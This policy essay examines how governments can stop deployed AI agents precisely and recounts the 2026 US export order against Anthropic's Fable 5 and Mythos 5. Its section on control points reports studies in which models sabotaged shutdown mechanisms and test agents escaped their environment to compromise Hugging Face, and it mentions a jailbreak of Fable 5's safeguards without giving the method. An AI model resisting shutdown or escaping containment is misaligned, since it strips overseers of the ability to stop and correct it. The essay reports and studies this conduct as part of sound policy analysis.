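# Why governments cannot act precisely on deployed AI systems, and what records of agents' authority would change

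## What is a deployed AI system, and at which points can it be limited?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that infers from its input what output to produce, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. For a long time, a person usually decided whether to act on that output. AI agents are AI systems that act themselves, using software tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists ordering groceries, reserving restaurant tables and booking flights as typical early tasks, and companies now also use agents to write software and run parts of their business. Governments sometimes want to stop one such system, or one group of its users, without affecting everyone else. A precise intervention is a government action that stops the intended target and little else. Whether a government can intervene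 precisely depends on how the system's parts fit together and who controls each part.

### A purchasing agent and its parts

In an invented but ordinary case, a furniture maker wants software to buy its screws, glue and fabric, so it signs up with an AI company that offers a language model over the internet. The model is a trained network that turns input text into output text, and it is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The AI company is the provider because it developed the model and makes it available. It keeps the weights on its own servers or on servers it rents from a cloud company. The furniture maker never holds a copy of the weights and only sends requests to the model. People in the industry call this a hosted model.

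A model cannot buy anything by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) illustrates this with email. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only outputs a request, and the email is sent only if the program that holds the email account sends it. In the furniture maker's case, a program passes the stock list to the model and reads the reply. If the reply is an order for 4,000 screws, the program logs in to a supplier's website and places the order. The model, program and tools together make up the agent. To log in, the program needs a credential, which is digital proof of identity or permission, such as a password or a cryptographic key.

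The furniture maker uses the system under its own authority, which makes it the deployer. It is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. But if a bookkeeping firm ran the same agent for forty small workshops, the firm would be the deployer and each workshop a principal. European Union law, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it, also distinguishes the provider of the model from the provider of the system built on it, such as a software company that sells ready-made purchasing agents. The paper argues that agents widen the gaps in what each of these parties knows about the others.

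A deployment is a model put to use in a particular product, by a particular organisation, for particular users. The purchasing agent is one deployment, and the provider's own chat application, which runs on the same model, is another. A running instance is one live copy of an agent. The furniture maker may have three running at once, one for each supplier. Someone can later stop one of them without stopping the others only if each has its own credential.

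Gardhouse and colleagues describe a real agent of this sort. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let Claude run a small office shop. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. When the Wall Street Journal hosted a later version, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Mistakes like these would not justify taking Claude off the market, because taking away the shop agent's means of payment would be enough.

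### Seven points of control

Somebody can also limit a deployment at several points between withdrawing a model and blocking a payment. The table orders them roughly from broadest to narrowest.

| Control | Who holds it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | The provider, with any partner that holds a copy of the weights | Every deployment that runs on the model |
| Stop a hosted service | The company that operates the service | Every customer of that service; the model keeps running on other services |
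| Disable a capability | The provider | That function, for all customers |
| Exclude a class of customers | The provider, if it knows who belongs to the class | All members of the class who did nothing wrong |
| Suspend an account | The provider | Everything else the customer runs under the account |
| Revoke one agent's credential | Whoever issued the credential, often the deployer or the service that accepts it | Any other agent that shares the credential |
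| Refuse the agent at the receiving service | The receiving service, here the screw supplier | Nothing elsewhere; the agent can go on buying from other suppliers |

The order is rough because controls differ in how much each affected customer loses, as well as in how many customers they affect. If the provider switches off web browsing, it affects every customer but leaves most with a working product, while excluding all customers in one country affects fewer but leaves them with nothing. Capability limits can also disable a customer's product. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists reducing the amount of text that a model can process at once as one option, and notes that this breaks every application whose requests exceed the new limit.

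A provider can exclude a class of users only if its records show who belongs to it. Excluding users by country is comparatively easy, and O'Brien and colleagues cite OpenAI's blocking of Italy as an example. Excluding them by nationality is hard. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models "by any foreign national" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not sort its users that way, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

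An account is narrower, but suspending it can still stop several systems at once. The furniture maker's account with the provider may cover its customer-service chatbot and its designers' tool as well as its purchasing agents. Large deployers can be more selective within their own systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a breaker that an organisation can use to suspend a whole class of agents. It is operated from the control plane, the layer from which the organisation manages its agents, so only whoever holds the control plane can use it. With such a breaker, the furniture maker could halt its purchasing agents and leave the chatbot running. The provider could not do this from outside unless it could tell the two apart within the account.

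A service can refuse an agent's requests, which requires less knowledge than limiting the agent at any other point. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A service can block an agent it can't identify, but this protects only that service, and the agent may try another.

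The table does not include telling the agent to stop, and Perez collects experimental evidence against relying on it. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These were staged dilemmas, and Perez concedes that nobody knows how often this happens in practice. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown roughly 16% of the time. An agent may also obey the wrong person: one shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. All seven controls in the table avoid both problems if they are set up well, because they act on the conventional software around the model and work whatever the model outputs.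 They fail if the agent can alter them or obtain another credential.

According to Perez, the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it, and halting it at one site may leave the activity running at another. Stopping an agent also doesn't reverse what it has already done. If an agent orders screws on Monday and someone revokes its credential on Tuesday, the screws will still arrive on Thursday. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore proposes recording, for each class of action, whether anyone can reverse it.

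### What changes when the weights are public

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the weights to itself. Some providers publish them, and anyone with enough computing power can then download and run the model. If the furniture maker does so on its own machines, the provider loses most of the options in the table. It can take the file off its website, but the copies remain. It runs no service for the furniture maker, so it has no account to suspend and no filter to tighten, and it may not know that the company exists. O'Brien and colleagues leave open-source models out of their framework for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". Theft or a leak of the weights has the same effect.

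Recovery is harder still because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), which studies how governments could lose the option of restraining AI, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which such models run, while a few GPUs in a single cluster can run the finished model. The paper also describes it as prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a model is gone.

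The two narrowest of the seven controls still work fully. The screw supplier can revoke the agent's login or refuse its orders, because neither step depends on the provider. O'Brien and colleagues add cloud companies as a fallback. These companies host most large-scale deployments, so they can help to identify who rented the machines and can switch a model off, much as authorities shut down the servers behind websites that sell illegal drugs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks on higher-risk customers, such as new ones that rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. A purchasing agent that runs on a handful of chips would fall far below such a threshold, so control through the cloud is much less useful for small deployments of open-weight models than for large ones.

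### Measuring precision

People tend to call an intervention "targeted" if it spared bystanders and "effective" if it caught the culprits, and a single order can easily be one without the other. Precision therefore needs two numbers. Purity is the share of what the order stopped that was the target. Coverage is the share of the target that the order stopped. If T is the set of agents that the government wanted to stop and S the set that it did stop, then

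purity = |S ∩ T| / |S|  and  coverage = |S ∩ T| / |T|,

where S ∩ T contains the agents that belong to both sets and the bars stand for counting. Engineers who evaluate search engines use the same pair under the names precision and recall.

An invented example shows how far coverage and purity can diverge. A service runs 1,000,000 agents, and the target is 200 of them, all run by one fraud ring. If the provider withdraws the model, it stops all 200 along with 999,800 others, so coverage is 100% and purity is 0.02%. If it instead suspends the one account that investigators have identified, it stops 180 of the ring's agents and no others. Purity is then 100% and coverage is 90%, because the other 20 agents keep running under accounts that nobody has linked to the ring. A third option is to exclude a whole class of customers. If all 200 agents belong to customers who joined in the past week,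 and those customers run 5,000 agents in total, excluding the class gives 100% coverage and 4% purity, and it stops 4,800 agents that don't belong to the ring.

The best option depends on what the remaining 20 can do. For petty fraud, suspending the account is clearly right, and investigators can pursue the rest. If each of the 20 could help someone build a biological weapon, a government might accept shutting out the 999,800. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which the company that owns a model considers keeping it open to a list of trusted customers. The company shuts everyone out instead, because the attackers could break into the trusted accounts and continue from there.

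The measure counts every agent once, so a hospital's scheduling agent weighs as much as a hobbyist's, and it ignores how long the stop lasts. It also works only if someone can say afterwards which agents belonged to the target. Still, it shows both errors. The closest discussion in the older literature is by O'Brien and colleagues, on false alarms in monitoring. An alarm threshold set too low leads a company to pull a model unnecessarily, while one set too high lets a catastrophe through. They propose varying the threshold with the severity of the response, setting it low for a mild step such as filtering outputs and high for a shutdown.

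### Six conditions for a precise intervention

Suppose the furniture maker's agent starts ordering large quantities of a solvent whose sale the law restricts. For an authority to stop this agent and little else, six conditions have to hold together:

1. The authority can find the deployment.
2. It can name who runs it.
3. It knows what the principal authorised the agent to do.
4. It has lawful power over a party that can stop the agent.
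5. That party has a control whose scope matches the target.
6. The authority can verify that the order worked, and can lift it.

Finding an agent and identifying it are separate problems. A supplier of solvents may notice strange orders but see only a login and the address of a rented server. Public information is of limited help. Kolt co-led the first AI Agent Index, a public database of 67 agents with 33 fields of information on each, and found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Even a complete index would describe only products, so the authority could learn from it who sells a purchasing agent, but not which of the many copies in use placed the order. Kolt reports that researchers have proposed identifiers for agents, along with ways to attribute an action to a particular agent and to verify on whose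 behalf it acts. The provider's customer list helps in part, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easier to identify than the people who use an application a customer has built on the provider's system.

The target depends on what the agent had permission to do. If the purchasing manager asked for the solvent, the company is the target, and suspending its account may be justified. If the agent misread a stock list, or an outsider gave it a hidden instruction, the company is closer to a victim, and revoking one credential is enough. The orders look identical in each case. A mandate record, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do, for whom and until when, would let the authority check the orders against the agent's permissions.

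Different parties often hold the legal power to stop an AI system and the technical means to do so. Perez regards this as the central defect in the present law, because the body with authority to halt a system may lack the technical means, and whoever sees the danger first may have neither. Perez analysed about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and retained 1,213. Roughly 80% of those show no stop. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, but for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents, so the proportions deserve some caution. If the pattern is right, new legal powers alone will not make interventions against agents precise, because there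 may be no suitable technical means of carrying out an order.

Someone has to build a control of matching scope before a government needs it. If the furniture maker gave all its agents one shared key, revoking that key cuts off every agent, even if a court wants to stop only one. Similarly, a provider can't restrict only some of its customers based on an attribute it never recorded.

To verify compliance, the authority needs to see that the solvent orders have stopped and that the agent has not resumed them under another login. A letter from the provider is not enough. Lifting the restriction also matters because the target is usually a tool somebody uses for work, and the furniture maker still needs the agent to order screws. Perez finds that existing provisions on stopping AI almost entirely omit the conditions for restarting it.

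### The deployment corrections framework

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, set out a procedure for graduated responses, including restarting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published it, and the term "deployment corrections" comes from its title. Much of its list of restrictions came from a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks, and its process was modelled on the US standards institute's guide to handling computer security incidents. It added the idea of a toolbox for models already in use, from which a developer picks and combines measures according to the threat.

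The toolbox has five categories. User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on a list. Access frequency limits cap how many requests a user may send, or how many users and applications a model may serve. Capability restrictions filter outputs, remove functions or limit the agent's autonomy. Use case restrictions prohibit high-stakes applications or cut off a model's access to outside tools. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying its weights. The table of seven controls omits frequency limits because they slow agents down without stopping any of them, but they are still useful when the danger comes from scale.

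The process for using the toolbox has four stages. In preparation, a company identifies likely threats, sets the thresholds that trigger a response, decides who may order one, and agrees on fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service. In monitoring and analysis, it separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the damage, then repairs the cause. In recovery and follow-up, it has the model tested, ideally by outsiders, before returning it to service. It also notifies customers and reviews what went wrong.

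One of their scenarios shows how the method works when information is poor. A company raises the number of requests that users may send per hour, which makes long-running agents practical for the first time. Some months later, a network of these agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips, and nobody can tell who directs them. Because the company doesn't know whom to block, it restores the old hourly limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers drawn up in advance. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits. The response is broad, but shallow and temporary, which is about the best anyone can do when the second of the six conditions fails.

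O'Brien and colleagues wrote their framework for companies, so it is of limited use to governments. A developer that follows it already knows its customers and can restrict its own models, but a government has to get both the customer information and the means of restriction from someone else. They also noted that a company might not act because it could lose customers, damage its reputation and help competitors that keep their models running. They expected this reluctance to grow as more businesses came to depend on the models. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many users depended on either.

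A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), made deployment corrections one layer in a wider defence that also includes risk assessment before release and continuous logging afterwards. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) classified how organisations had responded to actual incidents. Its categories include removing a feature, withdrawing a service or model, and limiting use in particular regions or sectors, so the range of responses that O'Brien and colleagues sketched has counterparts in practice. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies a similar principle of proportion to systems that have escaped human control. Its classes of response range from isolating particular systems to shutting down critical infrastructure, including power. The most severe class gives up purity altogether for the sake of coverage, accepting catastrophic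 collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome.

The phrase reached Congress in July 2026 in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI companies to act. The bill lists a "graduated deployment-corrections framework" among the things the Secretary should consider requiring. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, complained that in June the government had no graduated options and had to improvise with a trade instrument not designed for AI emergencies.

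## What happened when the United States ordered one group of users cut off in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export control, the trade instrument Lieu complained about, to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone, and the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

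Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic therefore gave it only to organisations that defend computer systems, through an invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the version for the general public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes its main protection, a set of classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

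### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release.

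The events began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs its models for cloud customers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon reported this to administration officials on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories.

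Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The 90-minute deadline comes from that one unnamed source, and Anthropic's public statement doesn't mention it. Anthropic received the legal order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), almost three hours after the deadline had passed if the source is right.

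In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", but he did not tell it to switch the models off, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic would have to apply for individually validated licences and faced financial and civil penalties for failing to comply, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Until Commerce granted a licence, Anthropic could not supply either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

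### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it suspended all users because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A network address suggests which country a user is in, and a payment card suggests where the user banks, but neither shows citizenship, so the provider cannot tell a French engineer in Boston from her American colleague.

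Even a passport check might not have shown which customers the order covered. Rozenshtein, discussing how such a control would apply to Anthropic's employees, says it covers only those who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. If the same definition applied to customers, Anthropic would also have needed to know each person's immigration status.

People who log in to the chat application are easier to sort by nationality than those who reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that foreign employees and contractors can also use a model through a company's internal tools or through agents that send it requests automatically. The provider may then see only the business customer's account, and the customer would have to sort its own users. The firm advised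 clients to work out which of their users had access to the two models and whether any were foreign nationals, information that many companies presumably had not compiled.

The missing information was therefore users' nationality, not what any agent had permission to do. A mandate record would have supplied this only if it also stated the nationality of the people behind the agent.

Anthropic did have some control over location. It was already keeping foreign adversaries out of its most advanced models, as Axios noted, and might have extended the block to every country except the United States. An invented example shows why this would not have satisfied the order. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 600 are abroad and 400 in the United States. Thirty of those abroad are Americans, and 40 of those in the United States are foreign nationals, so the order covers 610 people. A block on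 foreign locations stops 570 of them along with the 30 Americans abroad:

- Blocking foreign locations gives 95% purity (570 of 600) and about 93% coverage (570 of 610).
- Switching the service off gives 61% purity (610 of 1,000) and 100% coverage.

The location block is far more precise, but the 40 foreign nationals it misses would still be using the model without a licence, and Anthropic would be liable. The letter penalised letting a foreign national use the model but not cutting off an American, so a cautious company had a strong reason to choose the complete shutdown.

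The order also covered far more people than those who posed the threat. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Washington was worried about misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. The order also applied to Canadians, Japanese and Germans. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the underlying problem. Perfect nationality checks would have spared American users but not these groups, and would have left the models open to any American who had learned the bypass.

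The cutoff did limited damage because Fable 5 was still new. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said companies had not had time to build the model into their most important systems. He thought pulling the older and more widely used Opus 4.8 would have caused severe outages around the world.

### The dispute over the bypass

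David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account in a post on Saturday, 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the flaw, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

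Anthropic agreed that a bypass existed but called it narrow. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

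The public evidence on the severity of the bypass favours Anthropic, although the company supplied most of it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

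The government published little that outsiders could use to check its account. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its technical evaluations, review process and criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

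The claim that Amodei refused to act is harder to judge. Anthropic kept the models running through Friday's talks, but the public accounts don't establish whether he declined to repair a flaw or only declined to withdraw a product at short notice, without details of the threat.

Officials also disagreed about what would end the ban. For Sacks, it was a repair to the safeguards, which Anthropic could make. But an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic had no control over that work.

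### The security experts' letter

On 14 June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Stamos had organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed it two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, as quoted in AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026).

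The signatories argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Many already used other models for the same work, and the signatories judged China's models to be only months behind the best American ones. Cutting off Anthropic's models would therefore do little to stop attackers and would deprive defenders of some of their best tools.

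These two claims are in tension. If other models are nearly as good, defenders can use those too, and the loss is small. Stamos partly answered this in his interview with Hendrix. He thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding bugs, and Fable 5 had looked promising for other defensive work, such as automating the detection of attacks. His objection to the procedure is stronger. When the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows the reason and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. Anthropic, by contrast, had no written standard to meet.

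### The return in stages

Anthropic and the government negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the passage, which also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Nothing changed for Fable 5 or for organisations outside the list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time".

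The best-supported figure for this first stage is a little over 100 organisations. Semafor reported more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* cites a source for the same number, and *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Berker, 2026) cites NBC News for a figure of around 100. Anthropic referred only to "a set of US organizations".

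On Tuesday, 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In his letter, which Reuters saw, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

None of these conditions concerns the nationality of users, and the second also covers models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic published its own commitments the same day, including giving government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

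Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, by the company's own measurement, but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users worldwide, including foreign nationals. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

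### Was narrower compliance possible?

Anthropic could restrict access to Mythos 5 precisely, but only if the government redrew the order. Anthropic already had a list of vetted organisations. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The list was of little use under the first letter, because such companies employ foreign nationals and each would have had to keep those employees away from the model. The second letter exempted those employees, so Anthropic only had to know which organisation held an account, which it did. Nothing technical prevented Lutnick from drafting the order this way on 12 June.

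Agreeing on the list may have been harder, since the government could want to exclude an organisation even when its identity was clear. It did not fully trust Anthropic's choice of partners. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company.

A list also gives whoever draws it up considerable power over business. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had nothing against extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

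Fable 5 had no comparable list. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and most of them had never been vetted. Anthropic might have readmitted some business customers that could certify that all their users were American, but checking those certificates would have taken time, and each individual subscriber would have had to prove their status. During the first stage of the return Anthropic admitted organisations, and the nationality limit had gone by the time Fable 5 came back, so the staged return provides no evidence that such a limit can work at this scale.

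A temporary limit on what Fable 5 could do would have addressed the government's stated concern more directly. The flaw was in the model's safeguards, and anyone of any nationality who knew the technique could exploit it. Anthropic already had a way to divert blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It could perhaps have blocked a wider range of requests for two weeks while it trained the new classifier, though this would have made the product less useful to programmers. But such a limit would not have complied with Lutnick's letter, because foreign nationals would still have had access to the model.

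## Which US legal powers could reach a single deployment?

Lutnick defined the June order by nationality because he was using export-control law, which governs what reaches foreign people and foreign places. He had few better options. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported in July 2026 that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology under state laws and general-purpose statutes. Several of the general-purpose statutes let an official reach one product or one buyer. But legislators wrote them for machine tools, foreign assets, faulty cars or government purchasing, so they cover an AI deployment only if it happens to fall within their terms.

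| Power | Whom an order binds | Trigger | Narrowest realistic order | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Anyone exporting a US item | Risk that the item reaches a prohibited use or user | One product to one named recipient | Very limited |
| Emergency economic powers | Anyone under US jurisdiction | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | All dealings with one named foreign person | Federal courts, with deference |
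| Supply-chain exclusion | Federal agencies and their contractors | Risk that a supplier could subvert or manipulate a system | One supplier's products in one class of government systems | Federal courts; which one depends on the statute |
| Federal Trade Commission order | Most companies | Unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | One product at one company | Court of appeals |
| Sector recall | Makers of vehicles, medical devices or consumer goods | A safety defect or serious hazard | One version of one product | Agency hearing, then the courts |
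| Federal cybersecurity directive | Civilian federal agencies | A security threat to their systems | One product on agency networks | Little |
| State frontier-AI law | The largest developers | Failure to publish or report | A fine | State courts |

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations and uses. BIS can add a requirement by publishing a rule for every exporter or by writing to one company. Lawyers call the second method an "is informed" letter, and it has four steps:

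1. BIS concludes that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk. Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, the risk is that an item ends up with military-intelligence bodies in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela.
2. BIS informs the company privately that it now needs a licence for those exports. It does not ask for public comment. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign off either, as S&P Global reported.
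3. The requirement applies at once. The company must stop the exports or apply for a licence, and the other three departments do review applications.
4. BIS can later amend the letter, for example to exempt named recipients, or withdraw it.

Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such a letter covers one seller, one type of product and a few buyers, which is about as precise as a legal order can be. In June Lutnick named one seller and two products but covered every foreign buyer. He could have required a licence only for the military-intelligence users that 744.22 describes. Purity would then have been close to 100%, but coverage might have been very low, because a foreign spy service is unlikely to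 open an account in its own name.

According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Lutnick threatened criminal charges, which gave Anthropic another reason to read the letter broadly.

The letter also relied on the deemed-export rule in 15 C.F.R. 734.13, which covers the "release" of "technology" to a foreign person inside the United States. Suppose a factory in Ohio employs an Indian engineer on a work visa, and her manager hands her the drawings for a machine that needs a licence for export to India. The engineer is a foreign person because she is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The rule therefore treats the manager as having exported the drawings to India, although they never left Ohio, so he needs a licence. He would not need a licence if she had a green card.

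### Is remote use of a model an export?

Lutnick had authority over Anthropic's customers only if Anthropic exports something whenever a foreign national uses its models. The export could be the weights, access to the running model, or the model's outputs.

Rozenshtein considers the weights the best fit, because they are the actual technology. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would reach some of Anthropic's foreign employees but none of its customers. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

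Lutnick tried to control access, and here the government's case is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests it against a rule that BIS issued in 2016 to explain what counts as a release. BIS wrote that a person who briefly sees an item has not necessarily received its technology, and that "potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also taken this view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

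The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to software. With a lot of work, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. The analogy is imperfect because distillation is known to happen. But even if distillation counted as a release, it would justify limits on customers who send enormous numbers of questions, while the June order also covered a Canadian who asked two questions.

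The theory about outputs has more support in the text of export law, which defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyberattack. An answer reaches the user, so this theory avoids the difficulty over "release". However, Lutnick's letter controlled the models rather than particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that it identified no controlled item that the models were needed to develop or produce. If the theory is right, it supports a much narrower order than the one he sent, under which Anthropic would have to keep certain answers from foreign users but could leave everything else running. Fable 5's classifiers already did something close to this for all users, so the legal dispute would have been about how well they worked.

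Lutnick's other legal basis was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), under which Commerce may set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under subsection (a), several departments identify such technologies together, with a period for public comment. Kessler said no interagency review preceded the letter, so it is unclear when anyone identified Anthropic's models in this way. The provision allows controls on exports, so the government would still have to show that access to the models is an export.

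In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power to control remote use today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

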